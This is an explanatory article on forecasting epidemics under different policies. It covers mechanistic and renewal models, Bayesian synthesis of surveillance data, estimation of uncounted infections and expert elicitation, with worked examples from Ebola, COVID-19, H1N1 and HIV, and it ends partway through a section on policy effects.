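# Combining epidemic models, data and expert judgement to forecast outcomes under changing policies

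## What does it mean to forecast an epidemic under a given policy?

Epidemic forecasting means estimating how many people an infectious disease will infect, send to hospital or kill over a future period. Health agencies use the estimates to staff clinics, allocate protective equipment and choose vaccination sites. Much of the field developed through shared forecasting exercises. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) introduced FluSight, an influenza forecasting challenge, in 2013, and *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues, 2022) lists similar later efforts for Ebola, dengue and COVID-19. The most useful forecasts are probability distributions rather than single numbers. A forecaster might give a 50% chance that a country will have between 8,000 and 14,000 deaths in the next two months, and a 5% chance of more than 30,000.

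Human behaviour makes forecasting an epidemic different from forecasting the weather, to which it is often compared. *How to Forecast a Pandemic* (Reich, 2021) points out that a forecast of an outbreak can prompt measures that change the outbreak, whereas a weather forecast has no effect on the weather. Deaths over the next two months depend partly on what governments and ordinary people decide to do in that time, so a forecaster has to choose how to treat decisions that nobody has made yet.

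### Unconditional and conditional forecasts

An unconditional forecast predicts what will happen. A forecaster who does not know whether the government will order a lockdown estimates how likely one is and includes that estimate in the forecast. A conditional forecast is a probability distribution for the outcome, assuming that a stated policy is in force, for example that schools close on 1 March and stay closed for eight weeks. Other unknowns, such as how many families will comply, still widen the distribution. The forecaster assumes that somebody imposes the policy, which is different from learning that a government chose it. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a test of forecasting in simulated worlds, separates these two kinds of question.

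A small example shows why the choice matters. Suppose a lockdown has a 70% chance of happening. With it, the expected number of deaths is 10,000; without it, 60,000. The unconditional mean is

0.7 × 10,000 + 0.3 × 60,000 = 25,000 deaths.

The mean of 25,000 deaths describes neither case. If the forecaster is fairly sure of each conditional figure, the full distribution has one peak near 10,000 deaths, with a lockdown, and another near 60,000, without one, and 25,000 is an unlikely outcome between them. A minister who reads 25,000 as the expected deaths without a lockdown, and decides against one on that basis, should expect a toll nearer 60,000. The mean also doesn't show the effect of the lockdown, which is what the minister needs to know. It would be the same if the epidemic killed 25,000 people with or without a lockdown. It also changes with the chance that a lockdown is imposed. If that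 chance rises to 90%, the mean drops to 15,000, although nobody has learned anything new about the disease.

Jan K, who started the EpidemicForecasting project to give decision makers scenario forecasts during COVID-19, thought this problem severely limited the use of Metaculus forecasts. Metaculus is a website that collects predictions from the public, and those predictions already included a guess about what governments would do.

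An unconditional forecast suits a reader who has no say in the policy. A hospital manager cannot order a lockdown, so must treat it as one more uncertainty. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about vaccination advice, which is a decision for the CDC but an uncertainty for a hospital. The manager should still plan from the whole distribution, because a ward sized for the mean would be too large if there is a lockdown and far too small if there isn't.

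Anyone who has the two conditional forecasts and a probability for the lockdown can calculate the unconditional forecast. They can't recover the conditional forecasts from the unconditional figure of 25,000, because infinitely many pairs of conditional figures would produce it. Forecasters therefore have to estimate the conditional distributions first.

### Scenario projections

Runge and colleagues contrast forecasts with scenario projections, which predict what would happen if a set of conditions held. Modellers usually don't assign a probability to those conditions. Some conditions are interventions, such as a vaccination policy, and others are events that no decision maker controls, such as the arrival of a new variant. A conditional forecast, as the term is used here, fixes only the policy and averages over the uncontrolled events, whereas many scenario projections fix some of those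 events too.

The CDC's work on an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus disease, a type of Ebola disease, shows the difference. *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, 2026) simulates the outbreak, which was detected in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda in May 2026. The simulations run up to 22 August and assume that health workers isolated 20%, 50%, 70% or 95% of patients from 24 May. Assuming 50 people had died by 24 May, the outbreak reached at least 20,000 cases in 65% of simulations with 20% isolation, 17% with 50% isolation and 1% with 70% isolation. Nobody knew how many people had actually died by then, so the paper repeats the simulations for 100 and 200 deaths.

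The death toll to date makes a large difference. With 70% isolation, 6% of simulations reached 10,000 cases if 50 deaths were assumed, and 42% did if 200 were assumed. A conditional forecast for 70% isolation therefore needs a probability for each toll. As an illustration, equal weights on 50 and 200 would give 24%. Runge and colleagues write that, more generally, if a set of scenarios covers the important uncertainties and each scenario has a probability, the weighted combination is a proper forecast.

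These scenarios differ from policies in a second way. A ministry can pay for treatment beds and contact tracers, but it cannot simply order that 70% of patients enter isolation. The true isolation rate was unknown, but in ABC News' *Ebola outbreak in Central Africa could reach 20K cases* (2026), Satish Pillai, the manager of the CDC's Ebola response, put it towards the lower end of the modelled range. An official choosing between actual measures would still need to estimate how much isolation each would achieve.

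Readers often mistake projections for forecasts. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Imperial College London projected that millions would die without social distancing. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* recounts that the epidemic departed from the projected course once governments acted. That departure alone was not evidence against the projection, because its condition, the absence of social distancing, no longer held.

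Terminology varies from one group to the next. *Weighted ensemble learning outperforms statistical, machine-learning, and deep-learning models for varicella forecasting* uses "projection" only for an extrapolation that assumes past dynamics will continue, and "scenario" only for one with stated counterfactual assumptions. *Mathematical modelling for pandemic preparedness in Canada* divides the field into forecasting and "what if?" modelling, but notes that Canada's public health agency combined the two by including short-term scenarios for tighter or looser restrictions with its COVID-19 forecasts. The label on a published number is therefore a weak guide to its meaning, and checking the policy assumptions behind the number is safer.

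### How a mechanistic model carries infections forward

A forecaster who wants a different distribution for each policy needs a model that includes something the policy can change. Extending a curve of past cases does not provide that. *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections* extended the curve of the same Ebola outbreak from 14 July 2026 in three ways, two with growth levelling off and one with the recent increase continuing. The highest reached about 10,839 cases by 14 January 2027, but the count of confirmed cases in WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) was already 12,550 by 2 December 2026. The paper offered its curves as planning scenarios, not calibrated predictions, so the miss does not count heavily against it. The more basic limitation is that such curves contain no term for isolation or treatment, so an official cannot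 use them to estimate the effect of more isolation.

A mechanistic model derives future infections from how infection passes between people. The usual starting point is a compartmental model, which divides the population into groups and sets the rates at which people move from one group to the next. In the SEIR model the groups are the susceptible (S), the exposed, who carry the infection but cannot yet pass it on (E), the infectious (I) and the recovered (R). With N for the size of the population, the rates of change are:

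dS/dt = −β S I / N

dE/dt = β S I / N − σ E

dI/dt = σ E − γ I

dR/dt = γ I

Here β measures how readily an infectious person infects others, 1/σ is the average time from infection to infectiousness, and 1/γ is the average time a person stays infectious. New infections occur at the rate β S I / N, which rises as I grows and falls as S runs out, because each new infection requires an infectious person to meet a susceptible one. Policies change these same quantities. A lockdown lowers β, an effective vaccine moves people out of S, and quicker isolation of patients raises γ by shortening the time in which they can infect others.

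The basic model assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes this assumption as a convenience, since real populations rarely mix that way. Modellers can split the groups by age or place, or use agent-based models, which simulate individual people and their contacts.

The reproduction number, R_t, is the average number of people infected by one person infected at time t. (This R is unrelated to the R for "recovered".) Infections grow when R_t is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. In the SEIR model, R_t is approximately (β/γ) × (S/N). If β is 0.5 per day and people stay infectious for five days, R_t starts at 2.5 in a population with no immunity. This starting value is the basic reproduction number, R_0. Once a fifth of the population is immune, R_t is 2. If a policy then halves contacts,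 R_t falls to 1.

Forecasters can also leave out the compartments and work with R_t directly, through the renewal equation:

I_t = R_t × Σ_s I_(t−s) g_s

In this equation, I_t is the number of new infections in time step t, not the number of people currently infectious. The weight g_s is the share of a person's onward infections that happen s steps after that person was infected, and the weights add up to 1. The sum measures how much infectiousness past infections contribute now, and R_t multiplies it. R_t here reflects conditions at time t, so it matches the definition above only while those conditions last.

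Suppose the weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the last three steps, starting with the most recent, had 120, 100 and 80 new infections. The weighted sum is 0.2 × 120 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 = 98. If R_t is 1.5, the next step has 147 new infections. If a new policy cuts R_t to 0.8, it has about 78. One step later, the figures are about 179 and 85, because the smaller number of infections under the policy now enters the sum. Deaths respond more slowly, since people who die next week were infected some time ago.

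The CDC's Ebola model uses the same two inputs. Each simulated outbreak starts with one infected person, who infects a random number of others based on R_0, at times drawn from the distribution of intervals between one infection and the next.

### Bayes' rule and the three inputs

None of these equations tells a forecaster what β or R_t is in a particular country, or how many people are infected there today. Bayes' rule is the standard way to learn such unknowns from data. In words, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. In symbols, with θ for the unknowns and y for the data:

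p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / p(y)

Here p(θ) is the prior, p(θ | y) is the posterior, and p(y) is the constant that makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% probability to an R_t of 1.2 and 40% to an R_t of 1.5. If this week's case count is three times as probable under 1.5 as under 1.2, the weights on 1.2 and 1.5 become 0.6 × 1 and 0.4 × 3, a ratio of 1 to 2, so the probability of 1.5 rises from 40% to 67%.

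For epidemics, Birrell, De Angelis and Presanis (2017), in *Evidence synthesis for stochastic epidemic models*, write the rule with the hidden course of the epidemic, x, as a further unknown:

p(θ, x | y) ∝ p(y | x, θ) × p(x | θ) × p(θ)

The first factor connects true infections to the reported data. The middle factor is the mechanistic model, which gives the probability of each course of infections. The prior, p(θ), represents knowledge from outside the data, including expert opinion. A forecaster then draws many values from the posterior and runs the model forward from each one under every policy being compared. Mooring and colleagues used a rough form of this procedure. They simulated outbreaks with parameters based on earlier Ebola outbreaks, kept 500 that matched the assumed death toll and the timing of the first death, and ran those under each level of isolation. *Integrating adaptive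 human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) likewise keeps one model and changes only the future sequence of policies. It starts with the known sequence as a check, then moves to alternatives.

The mechanistic model provides structure by linking infections today to deaths two months from now and showing where a policy acts. It does not provide the values of its parameters or the size of the policy's effect. The parameter values can be very uncertain. Mooring and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that estimates of R_0 for Ebola vary widely between outbreaks. As for the policy's effect, the modellers behind the CDC simulations assumed that an isolated patient infects nobody.

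Surveillance data can provide precise estimates of many of a model's parameters, but only for the policies in force when the data were collected. A country that has never closed its schools has no record of what closing them does there. Memon and colleagues argue that a model's good record of short-term forecasts does not solve this problem. Using such a model to forecast the effects of a new intervention requires assumptions about how the intervention would change transmission, behaviour and surveillance, and the data often do not determine which assumptions are right.

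Experts can estimate the effects of policies that nobody has tried. An epidemiologist who has studied school closures abroad can give a range for the likely fall in R_t at home, which modellers can include in the prior. But the expert may be overconfident or may favour the policy, and data from the old policy will do little to correct the error.

Combining these inputs is difficult partly because the model depends on latent states, which nobody observes directly. In the Ebola projections, raising the assumed death toll from 50 to 200 moved the estimated start of the outbreak from about 19 February back to 29 January, which changed the estimated size of the epidemic when isolation began. Later case counts do not resolve this uncertainty, because the projections covered all cases, including those that no laboratory ever confirmed. WHO's count of 5,794 on 26 August, four days after the projections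 ended, included only confirmed cases.

The other difficulty is regime change. A regime is a period in which policy, behaviour and the pathogen are stable enough for the same parameters to govern transmission, and a new policy may end it. A lockdown changes the transmission rate β, and if it also changes who goes for a test, the same number of infections produces a different number of reported cases. A change in the pathogen can also end a regime. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub gathers six-month projections from many teams. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty*, an evaluation of the hub, found that the hub's scenarios held for 22 weeks on average before changes such as a more transmissible variant invalidated their assumptions.

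## How can infections that were never counted be estimated?

A forecast of deaths over the next two months depends heavily on how many people are infected today, which no surveillance system records. Many infected people have no symptoms or never take a test, and deaths usually come weeks after infection. *Reconstructing the course of the COVID-19 epidemic over 2020 for US states* (Chitwood, Russi and colleagues, 2022) estimates that only 22.4% of SARS-CoV-2 infections in the United States in 2020 appeared in the case counts. Statisticians estimate the rest by modeling how infection spreads together with how infections are recorded.

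### The state and observation equations

In their review of evidence synthesis, Birrell and colleagues express most epidemic models as a pair of equations:

x_t ~ p_φ( · | x_(t−1))  (state equation)

y_t ~ p_(φ,η)( · | x_t)  (observation equation)

The sign ~ means "is a random draw from", the dot stands for the quantity drawn, and the bar means "given". The state x_t lists the latent quantities at time t. In an SEIR model these are the numbers of people in the four groups, and modellers often add an R_t that can drift from week to week. The parameters φ govern how the state changes, as β, σ and γ do in the SEIR model. The data y_t are the counts for time t, such as reported cases or deaths. The parameters η describe reporting, including the reporting fraction and the delay from infection to report. Together φ and η make up θ, the unknowns in Bayes' rule.

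The state equation moves the mechanistic model forward by one step. In a deterministic model, today's state fully determines tomorrow's, while a stochastic model also includes chance. Chance matters most when there are few infections, because ten infectious people may start a large outbreak or infect nobody.

The observation model, or observation equation, relates reported cases to infections. Suppose 5,000 people catch the virus on one day and the reporting fraction is 20%. The expected count is 1,000 cases, but the modeller also has to decide how widely real counts vary around that figure. Under a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for counts of independent events, the standard deviation is about 32. A negative binomial distribution has an extra parameter to allow for irregularities such as laboratory backlogs, and its standard deviation might be 300. A count of 1,300 would be strong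 evidence of extra infections under the Poisson distribution but weak evidence under the negative binomial. The choice of distribution therefore determines how closely the estimated epidemic follows the counts.

With these two equations, the earlier formula for the joint posterior of θ and the hidden course of the epidemic splits into single time steps:

p(θ, x_(1:T) | y_(1:T)) ∝ p(θ) × p(x_1 | θ) × Π_(t=2…T) p(x_t | x_(t−1), φ) × Π_(t=1…T) p(y_t | x_t, θ)

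Here x_(1:T) is the hidden history from time 1 to the present time T, y_(1:T) is all the data so far, and Π means "multiply together". Because deaths lag infections, the state also has to include people infected in earlier weeks.

The posterior is joint because the unknowns depend on one another. For example, histories with more infections today tend to have lower reporting fractions. Each draw from the posterior therefore has to be a complete combination of parameters and states. Picking the best estimate of each unknown separately could produce a combination that fits the data badly.

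### Back-calculation

The simplest way to recover hidden infections came out of the AIDS epidemic. A person with HIV can go for years without symptoms, so health agencies in the 1980s could count AIDS diagnoses but not new infections. Brizzi, Birrell and colleagues (2019), in *Extending Bayesian back-calculation to estimate age and time specific HIV incidence*, credit the solution, back-calculation, to the statisticians Brookmeyer and Gail. It rests on one equation:

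A_t = Σ_s I_(t−s) f_s

A_t is the expected number of AIDS diagnoses in period t, I_(t−s) is the number of new infections s periods earlier, and f_s is the probability that an infected person receives an AIDS diagnosis s periods after infection. Surveillance provides A_t and studies of patients provide f_s, so the equation can be solved for past infections. Running it forward then predicts future diagnoses among people already infected.

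When deaths occur within weeks of infection, the same reasoning works with death counts, but it also needs the infection fatality ratio (IFR), the share of infections that end in death. Suppose 20 people die today, the IFR is 1%, and every death comes exactly 20 days after infection. Then 20 / 0.01 = 2,000 people caught the infection 20 days ago.

The same number of deaths today can go with different numbers of current infections, depending on how infections changed over the past 20 days. If infections doubled every four days, they have doubled five times, from 2,000 to 2,000 × 2⁵ = 64,000 a day. If a lockdown stopped the growth ten days ago and infections have been level since, they doubled only two and a half times, to about 11,300 a day.

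| | Growth continued | Growth stopped 10 days ago |
|---|---|---|
| Infections a day, 20 days ago | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Infections a day, 10 days ago | 11,300 | 11,300 |
| Infections a day, now | 64,000 | 11,300 |
| Deaths a day, now | 20 | 20 |
| Deaths a day, 10 days from now | 113 | 113 |
| Deaths a day, 20 days from now | 640 | 113 |

Deaths will be the same for another ten days whether growth in infections continued or stopped, so a government that judges its lockdown by deaths alone has to wait that long for any sign of an effect. Infections that have already happened will cause about 3,900 deaths over the next 20 days if growth continued and about 1,700 if it stopped. A new policy that only reduces transmission cannot prevent these deaths.

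The delay from infection to death varies between people, which changes the estimate when infections are growing. If a quarter of the people who die did so after 16 days, half after 20 and a quarter after 24, the 20 deaths would imply about 1,780 daily infections 20 days ago instead of 2,000. Because daily infections double every four days, the deaths after 16 days come from a larger group of infections and make up more than a quarter of today's deaths.

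Variation in the delay from infection to death also makes past infections harder to estimate. Suppose 1% of infected people die, half of them after 20 days and half after 21. A steady 2,000 infections a day would cause 20 deaths a day, but so would infections that alternate between 1,000 and 3,000. Modellers rule out such patterns by assuming that infections or R_t change smoothly. This is usually reasonable, but it can make a sudden fall in transmission at the start of a lockdown look gradual.

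The most recent infections are the hardest to estimate, because few of them have led to a diagnosis or death yet. For HIV, statisticians added data on infections diagnosed before AIDS develops, and later on patients' counts of CD4 cells, immune cells that become scarcer as the disease advances. A low count at diagnosis points to an old infection. Birrell and colleagues also mention that better treatment made estimation harder. Drugs that delay AIDS reduce the number of AIDS diagnoses without any fall in infections, so an analyst who kept the old distribution of delays from infection to AIDS would underestimate how fast HIV was spreading.

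Estimates of infections based on only a few deaths can be very uncertain, as they were at the start of COVID-19 in the United States. By 12 March 2020 the country had reported 1,514 locally acquired cases and 39 deaths from them. In *Estimating unobserved SARS-CoV-2 infections in the United States*, Perkins, Cavany and colleagues (2020) simulated outbreaks from imported infections and calibrated the simulations to those 39 deaths. Their median estimate was 108,689 local infections, with a 95% interval from 1,023 to about 14 million. Much of the interval's width came from the reproduction number, R, which they allowed to range from 1.6 to 3.9.

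The estimate was still informative because infections exceeded 10,000, several times the 1,514 reported cases, in 82.5% of simulations. In the median simulation, infections that had occurred by 12 March would cause another 827 deaths, 21 times the number of deaths reported by then. A forecaster who started from the reported cases would have missed most of those deaths.

### Why case counts cannot settle the question

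Case counts arrive sooner than death counts, but they pose a more serious problem for estimating infections. Expected cases equal infections multiplied by the reporting fraction, so case counts alone cannot determine either factor, however much data is collected. Statisticians say that the two factors are not separately identifiable from such data.

Suppose health agencies report 1,000 cases from one generation of infections and 900 from the next. If the reporting fraction was 20% both times, infections fell from 5,000 to 4,500 and R_t was 0.9. If the fraction dropped from 20% to 15%, perhaps because a new policy moved testing out of clinics, infections rose from 5,000 to 6,000 and R_t was 1.2. Both accounts fit the case counts, even though the epidemic is shrinking in one and growing in the other. More days of case counts would not show which is right if the reporting fraction could change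 freely every day.

An unknown reporting fraction is less of a problem if it stays constant. At a constant 10%, infections would have fallen from 10,000 to 9,000, and R_t would again be 0.9. But the total number infected would still be unknown, and longer forecasts depend on it because infection confers immunity. If agencies have reported cases in 5% of the population, a quarter of people have had the disease if the reporting fraction is 20%, and half have if it is 10%. In the second case, the population will run short of susceptible people much sooner. Modellers can eventually infer the size of a large epidemic when it slows for lack of people to infect, but by then the forecast is of little use.

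Choosing between estimates that fit the data equally well requires better data or outside knowledge. The prior can include experts' guesses at the number of undetected infections. Other measurements help because their errors have different causes.

Antibody surveys estimate how many people have already had the infection. In the simplest model, the probability that a random person has antibodies at time t is 1 − S_t/N, where S_t is the number still susceptible and N is the population size. These surveys also require samples from before the epidemic, because some people may already have protective antibodies from older viruses. *Incidence of 2009 pandemic influenza A H1N1 infection in England* (Miller, Hoschler and colleagues, 2010) compared 1,403 blood samples from 2008 with 1,954 from August and September 2009. According to MDedge's *Serologic survey ups H1N1 incidence 10 fold*, the survey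 found that about one in three children in high-risk areas had caught the virus in the first wave, ten times the estimate from clinical surveillance.

Antibody surveys also have weaknesses. Antibodies take about two weeks to appear and may later fade, and blood left over from hospital tests may not represent the population. Small test errors matter when few people have had the disease. If 2% of people have had it, and the test detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of everyone else, 3.8% of samples will be positive, almost twice the true share.

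Random testing checks for current infection in people chosen regardless of symptoms. Because the sample doesn't depend on who seeks a test, the share who test positive tracks true infections even when testing policy changes. If 2% of people test positive and a swab stays positive for ten days, about 0.2% of the population catches the virus each day while infections are steady. These surveys need large samples when infection is rare, and refusals to take part can still bias the results.

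Hospital admissions capture fewer infections than general practitioner (GP) consultations do, but their relationship to infections is steadier. *Real-time modelling of a pandemic influenza outbreak* (Birrell, Pebody and Charlett, 2017) explains that the share of infections needing hospital care depends mainly on the severity of the virus and on access to hospitals, so it should vary less than people's willingness to visit a GP. Once the beds are full, however, hospitals turn away patients they would have admitted earlier, so admissions level off even as infections continue to rise.

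Sewage contains virus from people who never see a doctor, so the concentration of virus in wastewater can show whether infections are rising even when testing has changed or stopped. Estimating the number of infections from that concentration is harder, because it requires knowing how much rain and other water dilute the virus and how much each infected person sheds, which can change with a new variant or with vaccination. Wastewater data therefore work best for tracking trends, alongside an antibody survey or a survey that tests a random sample of people to estimate the number of infections.

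### Combining the sources

Evidence synthesis puts all these data into one model, in which each source has its own observation equation but all of them share the same hidden infections. If the sources are independent once the state and parameters are known, their probabilities multiply:

p(y | x, θ) = p(y¹ | x, θ) × p(y² | x, θ) × … × p(yⁿ | x, θ)

The superscripts label the sources. The sources may not be independent if the same patient appears in two datasets. Multiplying the probabilities then counts the same evidence twice and makes the posterior too narrow.

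Uncounted infections can be estimated without a transmission model. In *An evidence synthesis approach to estimating the incidence of symptomatic pertussis infection*, McDonald, Teunis and colleagues (2015) used antibody levels to estimate how many people in the Netherlands caught whooping cough, multiplied by the share who develop symptoms, and compared the result with the cases that doctors notified. Notifications understated symptomatic infections by a factor of 10 among people aged 10 to 19 and by a factor of 69 among people aged 60 and over, so a single correction factor would have given a badly wrong age distribution.

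The antibody survey covered only 2006 and 2007, while the estimates ran from 2005 to 2011. To estimate infections in the other years, McDonald and colleagues assumed that, within each age group, doctors notified the same share of cases every year. They therefore treated any change in notifications as a change in infections, which is valid only if doctors' reporting habits did not change.

In London in 2009, schools closed for the summer, which reduced infections by limiting contact between children. Soon afterwards the authorities opened the National Pandemic Flu Service, which reduced GP visits per infection by letting people with symptoms obtain antiviral drugs by telephone or internet. GP consultations fell, but consultation data alone were not enough to determine how much each change had contributed. Many patients with flu symptoms also had some other illness, and *Efficient real-time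 monitoring of an emerging influenza epidemic* (2016) notes that government advice strongly affected how many of them went to a GP.

Birrell, Ketsetzis and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian modeling to unmask and predict influenza A/H1N1pdm dynamics in London*, fitted an SEIR model divided by age to four kinds of data at once: GP consultations, swab results from a sample of patients, laboratory-confirmed cases from the early weeks, and antibody surveys. Each source supplied information that another lacked. In an invented example, GPs see 20,000 patients with flu symptoms and a quarter of the swabs are positive, so about 5,000 patients have pandemic flu. If antibody samples show that 50,000 people caught the virus over the same period, about one infection in ten led to a visit. Repeating the comparison after the summer would show whether that share had changed.

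The synthesis found two waves of similar size in London, in summer and autumn, whereas surveillance had suggested one dominant summer peak. It also found large changes in contact patterns and in people's readiness to seek care. Consultations alone would have made the autumn wave look much milder than it was.

A later version of the model covered four regions of England. For London, Birrell, Pebody and Charlett estimated an initial reproduction number of 1.79 (95% interval 1.74 to 1.83) and a 43% fall during the summer holiday. Some of this precision depends on the model's structure. The estimate of London's first wave was larger when the model treated the regions as separate epidemics than when it included commuters carrying infection between them. The model also estimated that infectious contacts among children aged 5 to 14 during the holiday were under 3% of their term-time level. Children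 presumably kept meeting each other, so this estimate may also reflect other changes that summer.

The number of sources needed depends on the question. In *Four key challenges in infectious disease modelling using data from multiple sources*, De Angelis, Presanis and colleagues (2015) looked back at models of the 2009 pandemic in the UK. These models drew on four kinds of information: antibody data, GP consultations, swab results and prior knowledge of reporting probabilities. Estimating both the timing and the size of the epidemic required at least three of the four. They add that researchers worked this out only informally, but that a systematic check before an epidemic would show which surveys are worth paying for.

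### The United States in 2020

Most American states and counties had no comparable set of surveys in 2020, so Chitwood and colleagues worked from reported cases and deaths alone. Strong priors had to do much of the work that antibody data did in London. New infections in their model follow

I_(t+1) = I_t × R_t^(1/z)

where z is the serial interval, the average time between one case and the next in a chain of infection, about 5.8 days. With an R_t of 1.5, infections grow by about 7% a day. R_t is a smooth curve multiplied by the share of the population not yet infected. The model then moves people through infection, symptoms, severe disease and death, with a delay at each stage. It also gives infected people a probability of diagnosis that can change over time.

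The researchers assumed that deaths were reported more consistently than cases, so the model estimates infections mainly from deaths and the infection fatality rate (IFR). Dividing reported cases by estimated infections then gives the fraction of infections that were reported.

One model estimated that 28% of the US population had been infected with SARS-CoV-2 by 1 January 2021. The estimated share of infections that were reported as cases had a median across states of 13.2% from March to May 2020, and ranged between 24% and 35% nationally from September onwards. Reported cases therefore exaggerated the growth of the epidemic between spring and autumn, because part of the increase came from better detection. The model also estimated 404,214 deaths, compared with 348,055 in the official count.

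Estimates for individual states were much less certain. In Arizona, an estimated 45.7% of people had been infected, with a 95% interval from 30.7% to 67.1%, so between 33% and 69% were still susceptible. Two forecasts that started from opposite ends of this range with the same R_t on 1 January would soon diverge, because the one with more past infections would have far fewer people left to infect.

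These totals depend heavily on the IFR. Published fatality rates for each age group gave a national average of 0.35%, which Chitwood and colleagues thought implausibly low, so they rescaled it to 0.5%. For a fixed number of deaths, estimated infections are inversely proportional to the IFR, so keeping 0.35% would have raised them by roughly 43%. It was not possible to tell from the case and death counts which value was right. R_t hardly changed with the IFR, because a constant error in the scale of infections cancels out when the model compares one day with the next.

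### When the sources disagree

The American estimates conflicted with the CDC's antibody surveys, which used samples from commercial laboratories. In New York, for example, the measured share of people with antibodies fell over time, although the share who have ever had the virus cannot fall. Chitwood and colleagues argued that the surveys were biased because the samples were unrepresentative and antibodies fade. Across states, their own estimates had a rank correlation of 0.82 with reported deaths and 0.62 with hospital admissions, compared with 0.37 and 0.41 for the surveys.

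The correlation with deaths is weak support, because the researchers fitted the model to deaths. Hospital admissions are a fairer test because the model did not use them. The model still depended partly on antibody surveys, since its IFR came from earlier studies that had compared deaths with antibody results. Chitwood and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have inherited those studies' biases.

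De Angelis and colleagues point out that conflict is a property of the whole network of evidence and cannot always be attributed to one source. If antibody data and GP visits imply different numbers of infections, the blood samples may be unrepresentative, the assumed share of patients who visit a GP may be wrong, or the transmission model may be wrong. Dropping the weaker source removes the disagreement, but it discards information and may leave the estimate relying on the more biased source.

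Modellers can instead keep both sources and add a bias parameter, b, to the observation equation of a source they distrust. For a survey that measures a proportion, a common form is:

log odds(p_survey) = log odds(p_true) + b

The survey is unbiased if b is zero and overstates the true proportion if b is positive. The prior for b represents what the modeller knows about who takes part. De Angelis and colleagues recommend that the prior at least reflect the likely direction of the bias, because an unrestricted parameter can fit any discrepancy without explaining it.

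An HIV study from Poland shows how much can depend on this prior. Rosinska, Gwiazda and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian evidence synthesis to estimate HIV prevalence*, wanted to know how many men who have sex with men had HIV at the end of 2009, and how many of them had no diagnosis. They had a register of diagnosed cases, results from voluntary testing sites, an internet survey that asked about past diagnoses, and a household survey of sexual behaviour. The register and the household survey, for instance, are linked by

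diagnosed men = N × ν × π × δ

where N is the number of men in Poland, ν is the share who have sex with men, π is the share of that group with HIV, and δ is the share of those infections that doctors have diagnosed. The testing sites provide information on π(1 − δ), the share of the group with undiagnosed HIV.

When the researchers treated every source as unbiased, the model could reconcile them only by putting ν at about 0.8%. That conflicted with the household survey and with typical estimates from other countries. They suspected that the internet survey and the testing sites both attracted men at higher risk, and tried several ways of allowing for it:

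| Assumption about bias | HIV prevalence | Share undiagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the internet survey is biased | 9.9% | 93.1% |
| Both are biased, by separate amounts | between 1.6% and 11.0% | between 58.8% and 95.0% |
| Both are biased, by the same amount | 2.3% | 68.3% |

The model fitted the data about equally well whether it assumed bias only in the internet survey or equal bias in both sources, but one assumption gave a prevalence estimate four times as high as the other. When each source could have its own bias, the model was too flexible to estimate prevalence precisely, so the table shows 95% intervals for that row. The posterior distribution for prevalence in that case showed signs of two peaks, one at low values and one near 10%.

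Rosinska and colleagues preferred to assume that both sources were equally biased, for reasons from outside the model. People who volunteer for a test usually have some reason to worry, so data from the testing sites were probably biased. An undiagnosed share above 90% would also imply many late diagnoses, but only about 10% of newly diagnosed men were diagnosed late, and at least 27% showed signs of recent infection. Under the preferred assumption, the odds of HIV were about 6.5 times as high in both sources as among all men who have sex with men, so a true prevalence of 1% would appear as about 6%.

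The interval for that preferred version runs from 1.4% to 4.1%, which excludes the rival version's 9.9%. It measures only the uncertainty that remains if the assumption of equal bias holds. A forecaster who doubts the assumption can forecast with both versions and weight the results by the probability that each version is right, but that probability has to come from someone's judgement of who answers internet surveys and who goes for a test.

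## How are experts' beliefs turned into probability distributions?

In the Polish HIV study, the data could not show how unrepresentative the volunteers were, so the estimate rested partly on judgement. Forecasters have the same problem when a government considers a policy it has never tried. Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting a probability distribution from a person. Modellers often just ask a colleague for a plausible range instead. In *Challenges in estimation, uncertainty quantification and elicitation for pandemic modelling*, Swallow, Birrell and colleagues (2022) write that most, if not all, of the expert judgements in British COVID-19 models were informal and untested. The modellers did not document where these judgements came from, which made the judgements hard to criticise or improve.

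### What to ask

Experts' answers are easiest to check when the questions are about observables, such as how many flu patients hospitals in a region will admit in January. The number is known by February, and the expert learns from the error. Swallow and colleagues recommend asking about observables where possible. But an observable can depend on several unknowns. Reported cases, for example, depend on testing as well as infections, so the facilitator has to ask the expert to assume that testing stays the same.

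Experts can judge some parameters of a mechanistic model much better than others. A doctor who has treated hundreds of patients has a good idea of how long they take to recover, but can't observe the basic reproduction number, R_0, by treating them. *elicito* (2025), which describes a software package for elicitation, distinguishes structural methods, in which experts judge parameters directly, from predictive methods, in which experts judge outcomes and their answers are used to infer the parameters.

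It is often possible to ask about one part of a parameter and take the rest from data. In the SEIR model, an early epidemic that grows at a rate r per day has

R_0 = (1 + r/σ) × (1 + r/γ)

with σ and γ as in the earlier equations. Suppose cases are growing at 10% a day and people become infectious three days after infection on average. If the expert thinks people stay infectious for five days, R_0 is 1.3 × 1.5 = 1.95. If the expert thinks eight days, it is 1.3 × 1.8 = 2.34. The expert only has to judge the infectious period, which later studies of patients can check.

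The effect of a policy on R_t is the hardest of the three to judge. It depends on how many people comply, and Swallow and colleagues consider human behaviour especially hard to predict in a new situation such as a pandemic. Compliance may also fade as people grow tired of the rules. Experts' judgements of the effect are also hard to check, because R_t is an estimate and other things change at the same time as the policy.

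Splitting the question helps. If full compliance with a set of restrictions would cut R_t by a share e, and the share of people who comply is a, a rough formula is

R_t after = R_t before × (1 − a × e)

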